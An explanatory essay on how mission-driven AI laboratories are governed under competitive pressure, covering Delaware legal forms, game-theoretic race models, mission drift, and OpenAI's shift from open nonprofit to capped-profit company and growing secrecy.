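# How mission-driven AI laboratories are governed under competitive pressure, and why they become secretive

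## Missions, legal forms and the pressure to race

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began with a promise to develop the technology for the benefit of all humanity. The promise mainly concerned artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a company whose charter names a public benefit. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, Alphabet. Yet their missions are similar, as the comparison in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) shows. Google DeepMind wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Anthropic's charter refers to AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

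Keeping such a promise while staying at the front of the field costs more than donors give. Anthropic's stock market filing, which Lévesque cites, shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. So the laboratories sell shares and products, pay their researchers partly in equity, and compete for staff, chips and customers with companies that made no such promise. Lévesque concludes that all the laboratories eventually choose money when it conflicts with their mission. Whether that has to happen depends partly on an organisation's legal form, which determines who can object when it does so.

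### Whom the directors answer to

Directors have fiduciary duties, which means they must act loyally and carefully for a beneficiary or purpose that depends on the organization's legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most.

A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no shareholders and may not pay profits out to owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. No other legal form ties directors so closely to a mission, but few people can enforce those duties. Typically only the directors themselves and the attorney general, the state law officer who supervises charities, have standing to sue, and Delaware does not extend that right to donors. A donor who gave millions and believes the charity has betrayed its purpose must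 persuade the attorney general to act or find some other legal ground.

In an ordinary company, directors owe their duties to the shareholders, who receive the profits and can defend their interests by voting and suing. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for suing on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching texts for law students. But under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The rule protects a board whether it spends heavily on safety or nothing at all, and in either case a statement about humanity on the company's website gives the public no legal claim against the board.

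A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Profits still go to stockholders, but section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, in title 8, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Section 365(b) greatly weakens this duty. Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the benefit, and a balancing decision is lawful if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that gave profit 90% of the weight and the mission 10% would be hard to challenge under that standard.

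Section 367 limits who may sue. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, plaintiffs therefore need a stake of about $2 billion, but once the company lists, they need only $2 million. Listing allows many more investors to sue, but people who own no shares still cannot. The Delaware Code also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, by standards that its board adopts. The company need not make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

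Legal scholars disagree about how much the PBC form adds. It shields directors who put the mission first from stockholders who would call that disloyal. But, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes, the business judgment rule already gave directors of ordinary companies most of that protection, and the form gives stakeholders other than stockholders no right to sue. Becoming a PBC is also easier than it once was. The act that the Delaware General Assembly originally passed required approval from 90% of each class of a company's shares. The present subchapter requires no special vote to become a PBC or to stop being one. It does bar a nonprofit corporation without stock, such as a charity, from merging with a PBC.

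A charity can instead own or control a company. OpenAI adopted this structure in 2019 and capped what investors could earn. The parent's directors owe their duties to the charitable purpose, and the attorney general can hold them to it. The subsidiary's investors and employees receive profits as their contracts provide, and the charity receives what its own stake or those contracts reserve for it. Such firms have been rare in the United States since the 1970s and are more common in Europe. *Amoral Drift* reviews research finding that they are fairly profitable and keep to a founding purpose better than other firms do, provided that the charity's directors keep some distance from the managers and think of themselves as owners. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a laboratory that constantly needs outside capital.

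The last device is a special class of shares that separates votes from profits. At Anthropic, trustees hold shares that carry almost no claim on profits but let them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Ordinary stockholders still receive the profits, and the directors still owe the duties of a PBC board, whoever elected them. Because the trust exists for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce it. The trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Amoral Drift* argues that enforcement by stockholders is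 odd for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit, because stockholders might sue trustees who damage the company but are unlikely to sue trustees who approve something dangerous and lucrative.

PBC charters, charitable parents and trustee-held shares all assume that shareholders are the threat to the mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for how shareholders can push a company off course. In a large public company no single shareholder's vote decides anything, so even shareholders who would prefer a clean company will sell to a bidder who plans to run it dirtily at a higher profit. A board that wants to keep control therefore adopts the dirty strategy before the bidder arrives. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI laboratories have guarded against the wrong people. It points instead to their employees and the large technology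 companies that supply their computing power, both of which hold equity, and calls them "superstakeholders". Its main example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced the return of the chief executive whom the board had just dismissed. One episode is weak evidence for a general rule, but the source of the employees' power is clear, since researchers can credibly threaten to leave when other laboratories will quickly hire them.

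### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

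A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

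Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, their own included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team shaves a small amount ε off its safety, three quantities matter:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because it expects s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival wins at the same level of safety.
- In the races it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n.

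Teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. That point is a Nash equilibrium: no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Solving for s gives

s = μ/(ne), with a ceiling of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Reducing safety gives a team the same advantage in both races, but it adds less to the risk of disaster in the larger one, because that team's system is less likely to be the one that gets built. Lower enmity raises safety sharply. At e = 0.5, two teams choose total safety and five teams choose 0.4. The model shows the direction of each factor's effect but doesn't forecast its size, because the scale on which safety trades against speed is an assumption. Based on these directions, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries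 and merging teams.

More surprisingly, the model shows that giving teams information about capability can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the risk is 0.50 when neither team knows any capability, including its own, 0.67 when each knows only its own, and 0.67 when each knows both. When skill matters more, at μ = 2, the three risks are 0, 0.33 and 0.42. A team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for an average race, while a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its precautions according to its lead over the runner-up, and drops nearly all of them if the runner-up is close behind.

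This depends on some strong assumptions. The model has one race with one prize, and the teams choose once. They can use what they learn only to adjust their own precautions, and cannot sign an agreement, inspect each other's work or punish a team that cheats. Even in this model, more knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 0.78 when teams know only their own capability and 0.67 when everything is public. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports later modelling by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which public knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

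The model gives limited support to a laboratory that wants to justify secrecy on grounds of safety. The safest case requires teams to be ignorant of their own abilities, and keeping secrets from outsiders cannot produce that ignorance. By hiding its results, a laboratory can at most move the race from public to private information, which changes nothing in the example with μ = e = 1. Secrecy may be more a result of racing than a remedy for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China is likely to promote secrecy, which then makes a robust public debate about the dangers harder.

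### Why the bottom is higher in other industries

Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from this observation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They accept that AI companies could fall into a race to the bottom, and they argue that three outside forces prevent one in other industries: customers avoid products with a bad reputation, injured people sue, and regulators ban products or fine companies. Together these forces raise the "bottom" to a level most people accept.

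They acknowledge that each force is weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often developers and regulators cannot either. Much of the harm falls on people who did not buy the product and may find no single company to hold liable. Companies can move to a country with laxer rules. Lawsuits and lost customers would also come too late to matter if one system suddenly put its owner years ahead.

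What remains is a collective action problem: all companies would prefer that everyone be careful, but each has a reason to be careless. Askell and colleagues write the choice as a simple inequality. A company does better to be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where p is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. The letters a to d are its payoffs: a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. Cooperation becomes more likely as companies trust each other more (a higher p), as a and b rise, and as c and d fall.

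As an invented example, suppose a company gets 3 points if both it and its rival are careful (a), 0 if only it is careful (b), 4 if only it is careless (c) and 1 if both are careless (d). It then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. Now suppose customers desert a careless company whenever a careful one is available, so that c drops to 2. Care becomes the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Suppose instead that a regulator fines every careless company 2 points, which lowers c to 2 and d to −1. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so a penalty on every careless company works without the trust that reputation may require.

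*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that people respond to each other in this way. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of the main preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were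 ahead, though the statistical support for this was weaker and disappeared in one version of the analysis. Since every pair competed under the same rules, the experiment cannot show what competition itself adds. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in AI the public would bear much of the harm.

If companies copy each other's carelessness, they may also copy restraint, provided they can see it. Askell and colleagues therefore want laboratories to correct exaggerated beliefs about how far their interests conflict, work together on safety research, open parts of their work to oversight, and reward those who keep high standards. In the race model, Armstrong and colleagues treat knowledge about rivals mostly as a temptation to be careless, though they add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Askell and colleagues think such knowledge makes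 agreements possible. Whether those agreements hold depends largely on whether anyone can verify a promise and punish a breach. Their own examples suggest that goodwill is not enough. The US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has a better record than the chemical industry's, and they suspect this is because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it.

The paper is limited as a reply because it shows that the incentives could change, not that they have. It also assumes that first movers have at least a moderate advantage, though it acknowledges that late entrants to a market often do better. In that case, the pressure to race would be weaker from the start.

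### When a change counts as drift

Mission drift is a gradual shift in an organisation's activities away from its stated purpose, usually without an open decision to abandon that purpose. The definition is hard to apply because an organisation probably has to change its methods to achieve its purpose, and critics can call any change they dislike drift.

Researchers who study microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, have worked on the problem of mission drift for longer. Lenders that set out to reduce poverty often make larger loans as they grow, and many studies treat a rising average loan as a sign that a lender is drifting from its mission. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, argue that the average can also rise for good reasons. Clients with a clean record qualify for larger loans, and a lender may take on some better-off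 clients to fund loans to a larger number of poor ones. They say drift begins when the lender finds the better-off clients profitable and crowds out the poor. It is hard for outsiders to distinguish drift from growth that serves the mission. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity devoted to the poor, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian lender with more commercial aims.

A change of legal form does not by itself determine whether an organisation keeps to its mission. *Microfinance mission drift* cites a study of 39 lenders that had changed from charities into companies. The study's author judged that they had not lost sight of their mission, but the paper warns that such case studies may not generalise.

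A laboratory that sells a chatbot and spends the income on safety research resembles the lender with a few richer clients. It starts to drift when the product crowds out the research, for instance when safety teams lose computing time to a launch or managers shorten tests because a rival has announced a date. A fall in the research's share of the budget is weak evidence of drift by itself, since a growing laboratory can spend a smaller share and still spend more in total. Nor does higher spending show that the laboratory has kept to its mission if the danger from the systems has grown faster than the spending.

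The comparison with microfinance is difficult because "humanity" is a much less definite group than a lender's poor clients. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that general agreement on serving the public interest hides a lack of agreement about what this requires. *Redefining mission drift in microfinance* found that ASA, a large microfinance lender in Bangladesh, was reaching its target clients but had defined them so broadly that most of the population qualified. Similarly, a laboratory whose mission is to benefit humanity can describe almost any product as a success.

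A workable test for mission drift has to start from a specific, dated, written promise by the laboratory, such as a ceiling on investors' returns, a condition for pausing work, or a rule about who elects the board. A later change is drift if it weakens the protection the promise gave people outside the company without replacing it with something comparably strong. It is a reasonable change of means if the new arrangement protects the same people at least as well and someone other than the management can check that it does. If the laboratory openly renounces the promise, "drift" is too mild a word, and the question is whether it had the right to do so. A change deserves more suspicion if it comes just after a funding round or a competitor's release, with no new finding about the risks, than if it follows a failed safety test.

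Laboratories can nearly always defend a concession to the market by appealing to their mission. Anthropic's founders, according to Morley and colleagues, believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. This may well be true, but it would excuse almost any concession, so it cannot be used to tell good concessions from bad ones. Suppose a laboratory has a rule that it will wait six months before releasing a new model. It could replace the rule with outside testers who can block a release, which would change its means of pursuing the mission. But if it replaces the rule with a promise to use good judgment, it has drifted from the mission, even if every model it later releases turns out to be harmless.

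## OpenAI, 2015 to 2019: from open nonprofit to capped-profit company

OpenAI launched as a charity in December 2015. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google, led the technical work. In March 2019 the charity set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. Much of what happened between those dates is public because Musk later sued OpenAI and the court released the founders' emails.

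### What the founders promised

In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The post originally expressed the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which hinted at a limit to openness. That wording appears in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reprinted the post the same day, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible".

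The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI filed in Delaware three days before the post, has more legal weight and makes only a qualified commitment to openness. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes a copy. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", so the directors had to try to do so only where they thought it fitting. The certificate restricts private gain without such qualifications. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and none of its income or assets may go to a director, an officer or any other private person.

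OpenAI made its firmest statements about openness in its 2016 application for tax exemption, which the Associated Press obtained. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the US tax authority that it intended to make its research freely available to the public and would release software under open source licences. It did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or help develop commercial products. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that a charity may change such plans if it reports the change in its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

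In April 2020 OpenAI also weakened the certificate's clause on openness. The amended purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI now seeks to "distribute" its technology instead of seeking to open-source it. The sentence about private gain stayed the same. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits, gives the amended wording under the date of the original filing, but the California copy has the older text.

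Hardly anyone outside the board could enforce these promises. Under the bylaws of January 2016, the directors are the corporation's only members, and they elect and remove one another. In October 2015, Altman had proposed a "Safety Board" as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted contain no such rule. The state attorneys general could still act, but OpenAI registered late with California's. It had 30 days to register after first receiving assets in January 2016, but the form didn't arrive until August 2017.

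### Recruiting on the mission

While drafting the launch post, Musk told Altman that the post's "whole point" was to attract top talent. His draft admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version replaced this with "the work is difficult" and added a hope that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. Wikipedia, citing Wired, reports that Brockman drew up a list of the best researchers after meeting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and hired nine of them as the first employees. In 2016, OpenAI paid corporate-level rather than nonprofit-level salaries.

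In June 2015 Altman also suggested paying researchers partly in Y Combinator shares, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Musk offered SpaceX stock as an alternative, though in another email he complained that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary made the incentives less clear. Altman's idea had an advantage for safety, since a researcher who owns shares in many start-ups gains little by hurrying one dangerous product to market. The company created in 2019 instead paid its staff in equity tied to OpenAI's own success.

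The founders also chose people who believed that AGI was achievable and worth devoting a career to. Many experts were unconvinced. GeekWire, citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that the head of Microsoft's AI research visited OpenAI and saw no immediate breakthrough in AGI. The founders also judged one another's character by their commitment to AGI. In September 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever had begun to doubt Altman, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" People selected this way will probably accept lower pay and resist an owner they distrust, but they are less likely to ask whether OpenAI needs to build AGI at all.

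OpenAI had to compete for staff even with a member of its own board who shared its beliefs. In June 2017 Musk, who sat on the board, hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, to work on computer vision at Tesla. Musk wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me."

### The quarrel over money and control

OpenAI's tax return for 2016 (*Form 990*) shows gross receipts of $13.8 million. The computing it wanted cost far more. GeekWire reports that Amazon had supplied $50 million worth of computing for $10 million, and that Microsoft then agreed to what Altman called a $50 million "compute donation" over three years. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. By August, Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100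 million, because they feared the data centre alone would cost that much.

Musk had doubts about the charitable form from the beginning. In November 2015 he favoured an independent charity in one email, but in another he thought an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. A year later, worried about DeepMind, he wrote that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". In July 2017 Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year, add a for-profit arm for research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project.

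The founders then disagreed about who would control the new company. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that Musk own 51.20% of it and that they and Altman own 11.01% each, but they would not accept lasting control by one person. In August, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, had recorded their "non-negotiable" demand for an ironclad agreement that power over the company would be spread out after two or three years. Sutskever offered Musk three of six board seats, enough to block a decision but not to win a vote. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, and said that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or more.

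Brockman and Sutskever replied in a long email that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, from creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual.

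Musk ended the talks. He wrote that the others could either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would give no more money until they committed to stay. He had already withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that it needed either far larger donations and a stronger board, or a major expansion of AI work at Tesla. Karpathy agreed about the money and added that a laboratory that could not compete but still published its research might be helping Google "for free". Musk left the board in February.

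According to GeekWire, OpenAI says that Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure was necessary, and that the talks ended only when the others refused him full control. Quartz (2026) reports that Musk testified that he knew of the discussions but that Altman assured him no conversion would happen. He had meant his donations, roughly $38 million according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, for a charity. A jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

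The emails support OpenAI's account of 2017. That September Musk texted Zilis and others that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp", meaning a company with a declared social purpose. It is harder to tell whether anyone misled him afterwards. Altman wrote during the quarrel that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and 18 months later he was running a capped-profit company. The Decoder quotes a question from Brockman's private notes, "Financially, what will take me to a billion dollars?", which shows that he was thinking about personal wealth but not that he planned to deceive a donor. GeekWire warns that the exhibits it read are only a selection, filed to support Musk's case.

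Two researchers whom Musk needed prevented him from getting control in 2017. They had no rule in the certificate or the bylaws to appeal to, and the wider group of donors had no say. In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard of the plan for a commercial arm and wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could then build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

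### The Charter and its promise to stop

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Clark (2018), testifying for OpenAI before a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, attached it as the document that "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". It begins with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI intends to build AGI itself but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. Four principles follow:

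- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power", the issue on which the founders had just split. OpenAI's declared duty to humanity comes from this principle, and the public cannot enforce it. OpenAI also expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimise the conflicts of interest they bring.
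- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to adopt it. This principle also contains the promise to stop competing with a safer rival.
- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gives a charity a reason to race.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI will work with other institutions and provide public goods. For the moment that includes publishing most of its research, but it expects safety and security concerns to reduce this. Two years earlier it had told the tax authority that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission".

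The promise to stop is meant to avoid "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means having no enmity towards a careful rival, and teams without enmity choose total safety. The promise could therefore make a race much safer if rivals believe it.

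They would have had trouble checking it. Suppose OpenAI's leaders put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 45%, so the trigger isn't met. If the rival then succeeds, the estimate could still have been right, because things with a 45% chance happen often. An honest estimate would also require knowledge of the rival's unpublished work, and such knowledge is scarcest in the kind of race OpenAI feared. Outsiders could check the rival's progress against an agreed public test, or a panel without a stake in OpenAI could make the estimate, but the Charter provides for neither.

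The requirement that the rival be "value-aligned" gives OpenAI even more discretion. In 2017 DeepMind was the laboratory that most worried the founders, and Brockman and Sutskever had agreed with Musk that its head might create a dictatorship. They are unlikely to have judged it value-aligned seven months later. If OpenAI will help only laboratories it trusts, its promise may never apply to the competitor that is ahead.

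Inside the organisation, the Charter had more force. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that OpenAI tied pay and promotion partly to how well employees had absorbed it. This could encourage staff to hold their managers to the text. But managers judge whether someone has absorbed it, so the system could equally reward people who accept the managers' interpretation.

The newer principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026 leave out the promise to stop, as Euronews (2026) noticed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether it considers itself bound by the promise. If it does not, it has drifted from its mission by replacing a specific commitment with a general expectation.

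### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that took over most of the staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners with a right to profits, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The contracts opened with a warning that the partnership's duty to the Charter came before any partner's financial return. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission. Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors, sat on the board.

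OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the investment and negotiated that multiple in advance. For the first round, the multiple was 100. If an investor puts in I with a cap of k, and the stake earns V in total, the investor receives the smaller of V and k × I, and the nonprofit receives the rest. An investor who puts in $10 million at a cap of 100 can therefore receive at most $1 billion. The table compares this cap with a cap of 7.

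| The $10 million stake earns | Investor, cap of 100 | Nonprofit, cap of 100 | Investor, cap of 7 | Nonprofit, cap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $70 million | $430 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $70 million | $2.93 billion |

If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the nonprofit gets nothing from the stake until the investor has received that amount. Until then, the investor gains from every extra dollar of profit, as an ordinary shareholder would, and has the same reason to press for products. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared the limit to the return on a very successful early investment. According to TechCrunch, some people feared that the structure was "limited" in name only. In July 2019, as Microsoft prepared to invest $1 billion, its chief financial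 officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

OpenAI's later dealings with Microsoft suggest that she was right. In 2021 Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the goal people at the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, which Altman said Microsoft required before it would invest again.

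Microsoft also gained power over OpenAI's structure. In the March announcement, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. But according to a June 2019 internal memo cited by GeekWire, mergers and changes of structure needed the approval of partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft would have contributed 85%. OpenAI might still have been able to stop work on its own, but it would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with a safer rival.

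The caps changed over time. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different ones, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman in 2021 as saying the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 are consistent with that, since Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives a target of about seven times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* reported that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

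OpenAI dropped the profit caps in its restructuring of October 2025. They had cost investors little until then, but the company had grown so much that they were about to cost a great deal. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the caps reached only to about $272 billion, and by the time of the 2026 trial investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Altman's explanation that the caps had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort".

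### Could another form have raised the money?

OpenAI defended the new company by saying that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance". Zvi quotes Brockman's prediction that, if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

OpenAI had good reason to think that donations would not be enough. By its own count, reported by The Economist, it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion originally pledged. Microsoft's behaviour also suggests that donations would have fallen short. In 2017 it refused to supply computing at a heavy loss, but two years later it invested $1 billion in return for a share of the profits, exclusive cloud computing rights and a licence to the technology. OpenAI's new structure was not the only thing that had changed, since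 Scott had also become "very, very worried" about Google's lead. Even so, Microsoft seems unlikely to have given such a sum to a charity.

OpenAI may have had access to more charitable money than its account suggests. Zilis wrote in 2017 that Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the effective altruism movement, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. She gave no amount, and the donation would have had to be enormous for OpenAI to keep pace with Google. Vice cited a report that OpenAI created the capped-profit company to compete with groups such as Google DeepMind. OpenAI needed billions because it had decided it must be at the forefront of AI. A charity that only studied safety or advised governments could have run on donations, but OpenAI had ruled that out as insufficient in its Charter.

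Even if OpenAI needed investors, it may not have needed to offer them 100 times their money. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return, so Microsoft at least might have accepted a much lower cap. The first backers took a greater risk and may have insisted on a higher one. OpenAI also planned to earn money sooner than its tax application had implied. In July 2019, it said that building a product would mean "changing our focus" and that it would instead license some of its technology through Microsoft (Willison, 2026). Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI would refuse any licensing that conflicted with its mission.

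## OpenAI's turn from publication to secrecy

In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI described a new language model and declined to release the full version. Over the next seven years it came to withhold much more, including its methods, its models' weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy), its plans and the models it was still testing. Inside the company, it stopped some teams from knowing what others were doing. It also kept quiet about failures and discouraged departing staff from criticising it. OpenAI has often cited safety as a reason, and safety explains some of this secrecy, but commercial advantage or the wish to protect a reputation explains more of it.

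### The argument over openness

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's founders were already discussing whether to become less open. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had sent Musk a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The essay describes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability. If that can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever replied to the essay on 2 January 2016, in an email reproduced by the online archive Internal Tech Emails. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

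OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it. In his complaint, which Fortune (2024) quotes, Musk called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. The email is a good answer to Musk because he had agreed to it, but a poor one to the people who joined or supported OpenAI because it was open. In it, Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", a remark that VentureBeat quotes but the main text of OpenAI's post omits. In the year he wrote this, OpenAI still told the tax authority that it planned to be open.

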